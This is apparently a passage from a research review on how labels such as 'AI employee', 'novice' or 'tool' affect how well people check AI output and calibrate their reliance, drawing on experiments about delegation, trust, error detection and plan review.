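Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random but could not randomly assign which organizations had AI agents on their charts. Organizations with agents on their charts were more often large and more often in technology or financial services, and their managers were less senior and used AI more. When the researchers separately examined daily AI use, working in technology and organization size, none produced the same pattern, but these organizations may differ in some other way. The experiment therefore does not show that adding an agent to a chart would make managers check its work less well.

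The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had themselves used it to draft the documents. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier and had already drafted the documents. A manager could reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established colleague. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the name, the job title, the length of service and who had started the work.

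A newer version of the paper appeared in July 2026 with the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HCAMag, it still puts the loss of accuracy at about 16 percent among managers with AI agents on their charts. That matches the March draft, in which accuracy fell 7 points from 44, or about 16 percent.

A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. O’Donnell (2026) repeats the figure in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*. It probably refers to recall, the share of errors caught, which in the March draft fell about 7 percentage points from 37 percent, a relative drop of roughly 19 percent. Neither account mentions that the effect appeared only among managers whose organizations had AI agents on their organization charts.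 For managers as a whole, recall in the March draft showed almost no change.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the result as a general one. The article adds that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how employers would use AI. In the survey reported in the March draft, these attitudes were correlated with how leaders talked about AI, but the experiment found no effect of the label on worries about job security. Managers may worry more where leaders call AI an employee, but that could be because those organizations are automating more jobs.

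### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The robot experiment hints that people feel more responsible when a machine is their subordinate, whereas some of the managers felt less responsible when an AI reported to them. The two findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Hinds and colleagues compared a subordinate with a peer and a supervisor, but not with a tool. Wiles and colleagues compared an AI subordinate with a tool. People may feel most responsible for what they produce with a tool, less responsible for a subordinate's work, and less still for the work of a peer or supervisor.

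Hinds and colleagues had predicted that students would feel most responsible with the machine-like subordinate because they would treat it like a hammer or a pen. If that is why its rating was highest, the result supports treating machines as tools more than it supports treating them as junior colleagues.

Human likeness may also matter. Chip's metal casing reminded students that it was a machine, while the managers saw only documents and formed their impression of ALEX-3 from its name, job and place on the chart, all of which suggested a person. Both robots in the earlier experiment were called Chip, so it did not test the effect of giving a machine a name.

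The settings also differed. For the students, Chip's title lasted 20 minutes and had no consequences. Managers who already worked alongside AI agents with official positions had reason to take ALEX-3's position more seriously. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organization would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. If so, the label may have reduced checking by leading them to expect better work. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how many errors managers expected.

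The two experiments also measured responsibility differently. Students rated their own responsibility without having to take any away from Chip. Managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI and their leaders, so every point they gave the AI had to come from someone else.

Finally, the managers never told ALEX-3 what to do. They received finished drafts from an employee someone else had assigned to them, so the frame lacked one of its four parts, the chance to instruct and correct. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, an experiment with about 40 people, gives some reason to think this matters. When participants gave orders themselves, they rated their responsibility for the outcome at 82 percent on average if a robot carried out the orders and 81 percent if a person did. When they only passed on orders to another person, the average was 56 percent. A manager who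 briefs an AI agent may therefore feel more responsible for its work than one who only approves it.

### Robots in charge

A machine's title can also affect whether people take its advice. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto, in which 32 people did memory tasks and puzzles with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Pepper ran the session alone for half of them. For the rest, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants answered, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

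Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. As a helper, it scored about 60 percent on the study's measure of persuasion with both men and women. When it was in charge, it scored about 45 percent with women and 25 percent with men. Each condition had only 16 people, so the difference between men and women is based on very few participants.

Saunderson had expected people to follow Pepper more readily when it was an authority, as they usually do with other people. He suggests that participants did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority. But the two conditions also differed in whether a human experimenter was in the room. People who entered a room without one were often visibly uncomfortable at first, which may have made them less willing to take advice from anyone.

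If the result holds more widely, presenting a machine as an assistant could lead people to accept more of its suggestions, including bad ones. This could reduce disuse, but it could equally increase misuse.

Other research suggests that people are also kinder to low-ranking machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* states its main finding in its title. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with a robot called Nao as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. People took more responsibility for success than they gave Nao, whatever its role. They also took more responsibility for failure when Nao was a subordinate or a peer, but gave Nao more when it was a supervisor. The students in Hinds and colleagues' experiment also blamed a robot supervisor most.

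Supporters of the proposal hope that operators will be more tolerant of a machine they see as a subordinate and blame it less. But if the junior title leads an operator to trust a poor agent more, that trust matches the agent's actual performance less well.

### AI as a teammate

Some people take on more responsibility when they work with AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with either an AI or another person. The team made a mistake, in most cases a harmful one such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused it.

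Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In the first study, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves about 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The effect also appeared when participants judged somebody else, so modesty about their own part doesn't fully explain it.

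Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought an AI was less free than a person to choose what it did, so they expected the human to question or overrule it. Two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth or that people think it lacks a mind, did not account for the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and they asked people to imagine a mistake instead of having them work with an AI.

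These results do not contradict those of Wiles and colleagues, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person, not an AI employee with a tool. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' full sample also kept slightly more accountability for themselves with the AI employee than with the human one (about 58 points versus 56 on average), though a gap that small could be chance. Perceived autonomy could explain both sets of results. People may think a tool makes no choices of its own, an AI employee makes some, and a human employee makes many, and they may keep less responsibility for themselves the more choices they think it makes. If so, operators may feel less responsible as AI agents become more independent, whatever they are called.

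Accepting responsibility after a mistake is also different from checking for one beforehand. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants learned about the error and then decided who should answer for it. An operator may sincerely accept blame for an error that a few minutes of checking would have caught.

### Which results measure calibration?

A measure of calibration has to take account of how good the machine is. Most of the outcomes in these experiments do not:

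| Outcome | What it shows about calibration |
|---|---|
| Responsibility, credit and blame | Nothing directly |
| Taking a robot's suggestion | Nothing, unless we know which suggestions were right |
| Consulting Chip when Chip knew more | Whether people neglected useful help, but not whether they relied on Chip too much |
| Finding errors in the documents | Whether people told sound work from faulty work |
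| Requesting another review when it was needed | Whether managers judged their own checking correctly |

Accuracy in finding errors comes closest to the strict standard of appropriate reliance. Among managers with AI agents on their charts, recall (the share of errors they flagged) fell from about 37 to 30 percent, and precision (the share of their flags that were correct) fell from about 70 to 62 percent. The drop in precision suggests that the AI employee label did not simply make managers trust the drafts more. If it had, they should have flagged fewer passages, but at least as accurately as before.

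Applied to documents with 100 errors, those averages work out roughly like this:

| Label | Errors flagged | Sound passages flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 37 | 16 | 53 |
| AI employee | 30 | 18 | 48 |

Managers raised nearly as many objections to the AI employee's work, but more of them were wrong. That looks more like careless reading than greater trust. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might not have helped much.

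The requests for another review are harder to interpret. Almost every manager asked for one when nothing was at stake, so Wiles and colleagues also offered a version in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Most managers had missed many errors, so asking for help was often the right decision, although O'Donnell treats the additional requests under the AI employee label as wasted effort that cancels out the time an agent saves. Among managers with AI agents on their charts, requests matched actual performance about 17 percentage points more often with the AI employee label than with the AI tool label.

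That improvement could have come from managers asking for another review more often, even if they were no better at judging whether they needed one. Suppose 80 of 100 managers catch fewer than half the errors and should therefore ask for another review. If 50 of the 100 ask at random, the decision is right for 50 managers on average. If 72 ask at random, it is right for about 63, a gain of 13 points. The label made no significant difference to how confident managers felt about signing off the documents.

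None of these experiments varied the quality of the machine's work, so they couldn't show whether a label helps people match their checking to that quality. All five of the managers' documents contained errors, so careful checking always found something. With a more reliable AI, managers who checked less might have been using their time sensibly. A direct test would mix sound documents with faulty ones and include tasks the AI does well and others it does badly. Before starting, managers would estimate the number of errors in each kind of task. Researchers could then see whether the word "employee" changed only how much managers checked, or also how well they focused on the work most likely to contain errors.

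## Do modest expectations make people more tolerant of a machine's errors?

A manager who asked for a rough draft will mind its faults less than one who expected finished work. If treating a machine as a subordinate makes operators more tolerant of its errors, it probably does so mainly by lowering the competence they expect. The experiments with role labels did not measure this directly, but other researchers have changed people's expectations of a machine and then recorded how they judged it.

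### Judging a result against what one expected

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about modest descriptions. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so a modest description makes the same performance look better. According to assimilation theory, people see roughly what they expect to see, so a modest description makes it look worse. A simple formula can represent both:

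rating = actual performance + *w* × (actual performance − expected performance)

The weight *w* is positive under contrast theory and negative under assimilation theory. Suppose a machine gets 80 percent of its tasks right, and *w* is either 0.5 or −0.5:

| Expected performance | Rating under contrast | Rating under assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 70 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 |

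Under contrast theory, people can rate a worse machine higher than a better one. If they expected a machine to be right 50 percent of the time and it is right 70 percent of the time, they would rate it 80. They would rate the better machine 70 if they had expected it to be perfect. A favourable rating therefore doesn't show that people know how good a machine is.

*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people overestimated unfamiliar automation, and other work in which they undervalued AI after it made errors. If contrast theory is right, a modest description of the machine could reduce both mistakes.

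### A chatbot introduced as a toddler

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested the two theories with a chatbot that helped people choose flights and a hotel for a holiday. The researchers told two groups that it was modelled on a toddler or an "inexperienced teenager", both of which other people had rated low in competence. They told two more groups that it was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant or a "shrewd travel executive", both of which had been rated high. A fifth group got no description.

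The chatbot was really a customer-support worker typing answers from a database of flights and hotels. Five workers took turns and did not know which description a participant had read, so the quality of the help did not depend on it. Khadpe and colleagues used people so that the findings would still apply as AI improved. They excluded 13 participants who suspected a human, which left 140. The averages below are on five-point scales:

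| Measure | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease and usefulness, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease and usefulness, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

These results fit contrast theory. People who expected little were more pleased with the same service, and the language of the conversations did not differ noticeably between groups. Participants given no description had expected almost as much (2.99) as those promised a professional or an executive. The descriptions also differed in warmth. People were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot when its description sounded warm, but no more likely to want to keep using it.

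In a second study with about 120 people, Khadpe and colleagues compared five levels of competence. Intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. People who had received no description chose one after using the chatbot, and their answers averaged about the level of a recent graduate.

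Comparing the chatbot to a recent graduate, the most accurate description, therefore brought almost no advantage over the flattering comparison to a professional. Most of the benefit came from comparing it to a toddler, which was badly misleading because the chatbot had human-level skill. The subordinate frame presents the machine as a capable junior, which is much closer to the recent graduate than to the toddler. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the graduate and professional descriptions, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

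Modest descriptions also make people less interested in using a chatbot. In a third study, 80 people read one of the original four descriptions without using the chatbot. Their interest in trying it averaged 1.5 out of 5 for the low-competence descriptions and 2.95 for the high-competence ones. Their combined rating of how likely they would be to cooperate with the chatbot and tolerate its errors averaged 1.58 and 2.80, respectively. People expected to be less patient with a chatbot that sounded incompetent, presumably because they saw little reason to put up with it.

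Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people forgive more when they expect less. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they did not vary how many errors the chatbot made or how much harm the errors did. The chatbot's main shortcoming was that it couldn't answer questions outside its database. The experiment shows that low expectations make good service look better, not that they make people tolerate bad service. It also did not test whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

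### When the machine really is poor

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that highlighted apparent meeting requests in emails and offered a shortcut for adding the meeting to the user's calendar. In pretests, people expected it to be about 75 percent accurate, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50 percent to make sure it would disappoint users.

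Participants dealt with 20 emails, of which the assistant classified ten correctly. One version made eight false detections and missed two requests, while the other made two false detections and missed eight requests. Before starting, some people received one of three kinds of preparation: a dial that showed the 50 percent accuracy, examples of how the assistant classified sentences, or a slider for choosing between more false detections and more missed requests. Others received none. Afterwards they rated how acceptable the assistant was on a seven-point scale:

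| Version | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly missed requests | 4.56 | 5.23 |
| Mostly false detections | 6.02 | 5.57 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The gap in the second row existed before the task began, so preparation seems to have made no difference there.

Even without preparation, people liked the version with false detections better. A wrong highlight is easy to ignore, but after a missed request the user has to find it and enter the meeting by hand. Preparation therefore raised tolerance of the more burdensome errors, while tolerance of the nearly harmless ones had little room to rise. Even the burdensome errors involved only a little extra work, and nobody missed a real meeting.

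Preparation made people accept the assistant more, but it did not make them handle the emails more accurately or faster. The version they came to accept found only five of the 13 meeting requests, so anyone who relied on its highlights in real life would miss most of their invitations. More tolerance of such an assistant is useful only if people keep reading their emails.

The slider had the clearest effect of the three kinds of preparation, although the researchers had chosen the assistant's errors in advance. Acceptance fell by 0.81 points over the task among people without preparation, but by only 0.17 among those who had used the slider. These groups were small, with 23 and 18 people. As with Dietvorst and colleagues' adjustable forecasts, feeling in control may have mattered more than how much control people had.

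In a separate study with 116 people, Kocielnik and colleagues found that those who saw the dial estimated the assistant's accuracy about 11 points lower than those who did not. Their estimates were still well above the 50 percent the dial showed.

### Modest robots and trainee robots

Low expectations also helped in an experiment with robot pets. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, gave 24 people either high or low expectations of what a robot could do, then let them interact with a Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or an AIBO, a robot dog. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. The researchers had considered the opposite result likely, because people often look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The experiment had only about six people for each combination of robot and expectation, so it supports contrast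 theory only weakly. The higher competence ratings may also have been less accurate.

People expect a trainee to improve, unlike a machine that is just weak. In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021), 138 people remotely taught robots how they liked their food prepared. The robots got better over several practice rounds, then made no error, a small one or a big one at the end, depending on the group. The researchers had chosen the errors by asking 173 other people how serious various kitchen mistakes would be.

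Aliasghari and colleagues expected people teaching a robot to overlook a small late mistake if the robot had clearly improved. Instead, even one small error significantly reduced trust, and a big error reduced it more. This counts against the idea that people make allowances for a learner. It also limits what we can conclude from Reich and colleagues' finding that people avoid algorithms less when told the algorithms can learn.

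The timing of the error may explain the loss of trust. Aliasghari (2021), in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, reports that teachers thought better of the robots as they improved. By the last round, the teachers may have stopped expecting beginners' mistakes. They could also have reasonably taken a late error as a sign that the robot had not learned the task. Presenting the robots as trainees may still have reduced the loss of trust somewhat, but testing this would have required a group that saw the same errors from a robot presented as fully trained.

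On average, the teachers did at least lose more trust over serious mistakes than trivial ones, as a supervisor should.

### Novices and experts

People may interpret "novice" differently when it describes a machine. In the dissertation *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen airline luggage with advice from either a person or an automated aid. Participants believed the adviser was a novice or an expert, and its actual accuracy was high or low.

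Participants depended more on a "novice" aid than on a "novice" person, which suggests that the word lowered their opinion of a machine less than of a human. An operator who hears that a program is a beginner may still assume that it makes no computing errors. But when "expert" automation made errors, participants complied with it and relied on it much less than they did with "expert" humans. They still always reported more trust in automation than in humans, so ratings alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

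Both comparisons are between machines and people, so they don't directly test whether trust in a machine is more fragile when it has a grand title than when it is described modestly. That test would compare a "novice" machine with an "expert" one after both made the same errors.

A larger fall in trust after an error may also be reasonable. Suppose the simple Bayesian learner from earlier treats a description as equivalent to ten previous cases, with "expert" counting as 9.5 successes in ten and "novice" as six in ten. One failure then lowers the estimate for the expert from 95 to 86 percent and the estimate for the novice from 60 to 55 percent. The expert's estimate falls more but remains far higher than the novice's. To judge whether people overreacted, a researcher would have to compare their reliance after the error with the aid's actual accuracy.

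### Assistants and interns

Companies commonly call AI products assistants, which sounds like a subordinate's title but doesn't necessarily lower expectations. *Imposing AI* (2025), an analysis of how software companies promote AI features, argues that the word suggests work as good as a person's. The word also puts responsibility on users, because an assistant needs a proper briefing. A user who gets a bad answer may blame the wording of their request, and so tolerate the error without learning what the system can't do.

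*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, found that people who thought of AI as an assistant, friend or teacher tended to trust it more and be more willing to adopt it. So did people who compared it to a library, a brain or a god. People may choose flattering comparisons because they already like AI. After accounting for demographics and AI use, the metaphors explained only another 3 percent of the variation in trust and 2 percent in willingness to adopt.

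People also often suggest treating a language model as an intern, someone bright and willing whose work needs review. An intern would probably fall near the young student and the recent graduate in Khadpe and colleagues' study, whose competence other people had rated at 2.7 and 3.4 out of 5. Neither description did significantly better than "trained professional", so calling the model an intern may not be enough to make people much more tolerant of its errors. It could still remind them to review the work, but the study did not measure that.

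Brief descriptions of language models have had limited effects in other experiments. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants saw one of four sets of material about language models, then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was sometimes wrong. The videos changed which mental capacities people thought such models had. They also had subtler effects on how people used Theta's answers, but did not change how much people relied on it overall.

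More impressive titles can also fail to increase trust. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that people who received health advice trusted an "AI nurse" no more than a general-purpose chatbot. How intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than its source. Neither experiment used a modest label, but both suggest that a title has less influence when people can read and judge the answer themselves.

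### How long a description lasts

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. People used Khadpe and colleagues' chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes, and Kocielnik and colleagues' participants spent about five minutes on the emails. However, Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which expectations formed before use still affected people's opinions of a service after weeks of using it.

Experience can also change trust quickly. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 71 students tried the coding assistant Copilot during a lecture. Afterwards, 49 percent said they trusted it more and 17 percent said less. Some of those who trusted it more said they had learned about its features, so the lecture may have contributed as much as Copilot's performance.

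The Bayesian learner gives a rough idea of how fast a description should fade. Suppose the machine is really right 80 percent of the time, and the learner again treats the description as ten imagined cases:

| Cases seen | Estimate after "expert" | Estimate after "novice" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 percent | 60 percent | 35 points |
| 10 | 87.5 percent | 70 percent | 17.5 points |
| 40 | 83 percent | 76 percent | 7 points |
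| 90 | 81.5 percent | 78 percent | 3.5 points |

Half the gap is gone after ten cases and nine-tenths after 90. Real people would probably take longer, because Biswas and colleagues' participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have.

The table also assumes that the learner finds out about every error. Operators who trust a machine check it less and so see fewer of its errors. The effect of a modest description may therefore wear off faster than that of a boastful one, provided people use the machine at all, and operators then lose that reason to keep checking.

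### More tolerance or better reliance?

Another weakness of a general description is that it applies to every task equally. The machine in the first example got all 60 routine cases right but only 30 of the 40 unusual ones. An operator who hears "expert" might expect it to be right every time, while one who hears "novice" might expect 75 percent accuracy. The first expectation is correct only for routine cases, and the second only for unusual ones.

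Suppose an operator loses 2 units by making a check and 30 by missing an error, and a check always exposes any error present. An operator who expects no errors has no reason to check, while one who expects errors in a quarter of cases will check everything.

| What the operator expects | Cases checked | Cost of checks | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert at everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
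| A novice at everything | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| An expert at routine cases and a novice at unusual ones | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The modest description gives a better result than the flattering one here because missed errors do a lot of damage. If each missed error lost only 10 units, the operator who expected an expert would lose 100 in total, which is less than an operator who checked everything would lose. An operator who thinks of the machine as a novice may also stop giving it the routine cases, which it never gets wrong.

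## What else helps operators rely on automation where it is good?

A modest description of a machine lowers an operator's expectations of all its work, including the work it does well. Training, displays and review procedures can instead target the cases where the machine is wrong. A comparison of any of these with treating the machine as a subordinate must count both how often operators accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

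### Measuring reliance from both sides

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test of how well people work with AI has to measure whether they leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors, because someone who rejects all of the AI's output will catch every error.

Most experiments have people answer a question, see the machine's advice and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Researchers need the first answer because a person who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have already known the answer. Many therefore count only the cases where person and machine disagree at first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which each person made 30 decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share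 of right advice that they don't switch to.

Suppose an operator and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The machine is right on 60 and the operator on 40. After seeing the machine's answers, the operator makes these final choices:

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the machine | 42 | 18 | 60 |
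| Operator keeps own answer | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The operator follows the machine 60 times, as often as it is right, so the overall rate of reliance looks perfect. But the operator follows it in 18 of the 40 cases where it is wrong (45 percent over-reliance) and rejects it in 18 of the 60 cases where it is right (30 percent under-reliance). The operator gets 64 answers right, only four more than they would by following the machine every time.

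A general warning would make this operator perform worse. If it led them to reject a random third of the advice they would otherwise have accepted, they would follow the machine on 28 questions where it is right and 12 where it is wrong, and their score would fall from 64 to 56.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two faults with three reference scores:

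- The baseline is the better of always following the machine and always following oneself. In the example it is 60.
- The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would score with the same information. The example assumes that this information is enough to settle every question, so the benchmark is 100.
- The restricted benchmark is the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach while following the machine exactly as often as the operator did.

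Two kinds of loss follow, each expressed as a share of the possible gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The next table adds a second operator, who accepts all 60 of the machine's right answers and 20 of its 40 wrong ones.

| | First operator | Second operator |
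|---|---|---|
| Times the machine is followed | 60 | 80 |
| Restricted benchmark | 100 | 80 |
| Actual score | 64 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.9 | 0 |

The second operator relies on the machine too often but still does much better than the first. The second would benefit from accepting its advice less often, while the first needs help telling good advice from bad.

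Real users seem to resemble the first operator more, at least in one well-known case. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. When the advice came with explanations, people accepted it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. The experimenters suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Their main calculation assumes a very well-informed ideal decision-maker, which exaggerates the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusion. A frame that only raised or lowered trust could therefore have improved these people's performance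 very little.

### Training that includes failures

People can learn where a machine fails by experiencing its failures in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the system missing faults, while others were only told that it might fail.

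People who had experienced misses in training checked the alarms more and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded (omission errors). But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more than the others, and they followed wrong diagnoses just as often. The training seems to have taught them only about the type of failure they had seen. Operators need such specific knowledge, but trainers would have to demonstrate each type of failure separately. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit for diagnoses.

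Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems right about eliminating the bias entirely and about the commission errors in this experiment, but omission errors fell, which shows that training can reduce part of the problem.

Teaching people about a language model's failures also has uneven effects. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people studied a model's failure patterns before using it and became better at anticipating its failures on questions from ten subjects, but worse on questions from four. A lesson that is sound for one subject can evidently mislead people in another, so trainers should test the results in each subject.

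### Showing confidence and uncertainty

A machine can also indicate how likely it is to be wrong in each case. Suppose a display marks 40 of the 100 disputed answers above as doubtful, and 30 of these are wrong. If the first operator follows the machine on all but the marked answers, they still follow it 60 times but score 80 instead of 64. The whole improvement comes from choosing better when to follow it.

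Experiments have not reliably shown such gains. Raees and Papangelis list displaying AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though only one study tested it. They also list explanations based on examples or on important features as having no effect.

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy has worked a little better. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People who saw the AI's accuracy alongside its answer had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced it. This is hard to explain, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review and so couldn't show which ones were doubtful. The experiment is also a poor test of whether people could spot the AI's errors, because the AI was so much better at the task that they would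 have done best to follow it every time.

Designers can use a machine's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a good sign of error. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had right. On the questions it had wrong, their accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5 points, so there was no sign that the AI's errors made people less accurate. This approach saves people from reviewing the high-confidence answers, but it also means nobody checks those answers for mistakes.

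### Telling people about specific limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disclosing an AI's weakness helps people without medical training judge it. (XAI is explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output.) The 418 participants, a representative UK sample, each looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that influenced it.

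Participants first received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Only the fifth introduction made a consistent difference, and it raised trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had learned of the weakness rated their trust in individual predictions at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.67 for those who had seen no examples. They also thought the AI was more accurate. Perhaps they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or felt they now understood the system. This may reassure a company that fears losing customers by admitting a weakness, but the disclosure did not work as a warning, because it made people trust the system more.

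The evidence on calibration is weaker. Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and disclosure significantly affected how closely they matched on three. The set of images people saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, while the introductions added about 3 percent.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. The same lack of feedback limits learning from ordinary use. The disclosed weakness was also hard to apply, because nobody looking at a single image can tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. Participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would change anyone's decision to see a doctor.

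### Deciding before seeing the advice

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). One remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think. Raees and Papangelis count it among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance.

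The benefit is not consistent. Fogliato and others had people estimate the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. One group saw an AI's estimate along with the case, while the other made its own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives and false negatives. Guo and colleagues think the result may need to be re-examined because the best achievable scores differed between the groups.

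Deciding first also adds work, because the operator does the task and then reviews the machine's version. In the earlier pasteurization example, manual control took 4 units of effort and automatic control took 6 units of overhead. An operator who worked out each pump setting before seeing the controller's would have both, for a total of 10 units. Ordinary automatic control had a total of 16 units, including 10 lost to errors, so deciding first would be better only if it cut that loss to below 6. Deciding first could be worthwhile for a radiologist who needs a minute to form an opinion, but not for someone who would have to write a whole program before looking at an agent's.

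### Approving an agent's plan

Reviewing an agent's plan is a compromise, because the user can correct the plan without doing the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent carried out six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and arranging a trip. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

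| What users controlled | Trust in the plan matched its quality | Average plan quality, out of 5 | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 percent | 3.8 | 54 percent |
| Actions only | 50 percent | 3.8 | 53 percent |
| Plan only | 50 percent | 3.6 | 47 percent |
| Plan and actions | 50 percent | 3.7 | 56 percent |

Editing did not improve calibration. Most people trusted both the three good plans and the three flawed ones. The differences in correct outcomes were also too small and inconsistent to show an overall benefit.

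Letting users edit the agent's plan fixed one kind of flaw. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could do only one thing per step, so it never completed the task unless someone split the step. With editing, 10 to 13 percent of attempts succeeded. But users also damaged good plans. Success on the alarm task fell from 95 percent when users controlled nothing to 75 percent when they could edit the plan. Letting users check the agent's actions was more useful. In the travel task, the agent had a good plan but often picked an itinerary that broke the user's instructions, and checking raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent.

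Involvement also increased users' workload and made them less confident. He et al. had planned to pay for 30 minutes of work, but paid participants who controlled both stages for 40. Current agents make far fewer mistakes than the one in the study, so its success rates are out of date. But better agents produce more correct plans, which were the ones users tended to spoil. Some of that damage may be due to the study's unusual rule that each step could contain only one action.

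Professional developers with current agents did better, but took longer. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a tool that shows a coding agent's plan with its assumptions and decisions marked. Developers can comment on each part and add tests the result must pass. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with this tool and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

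| | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
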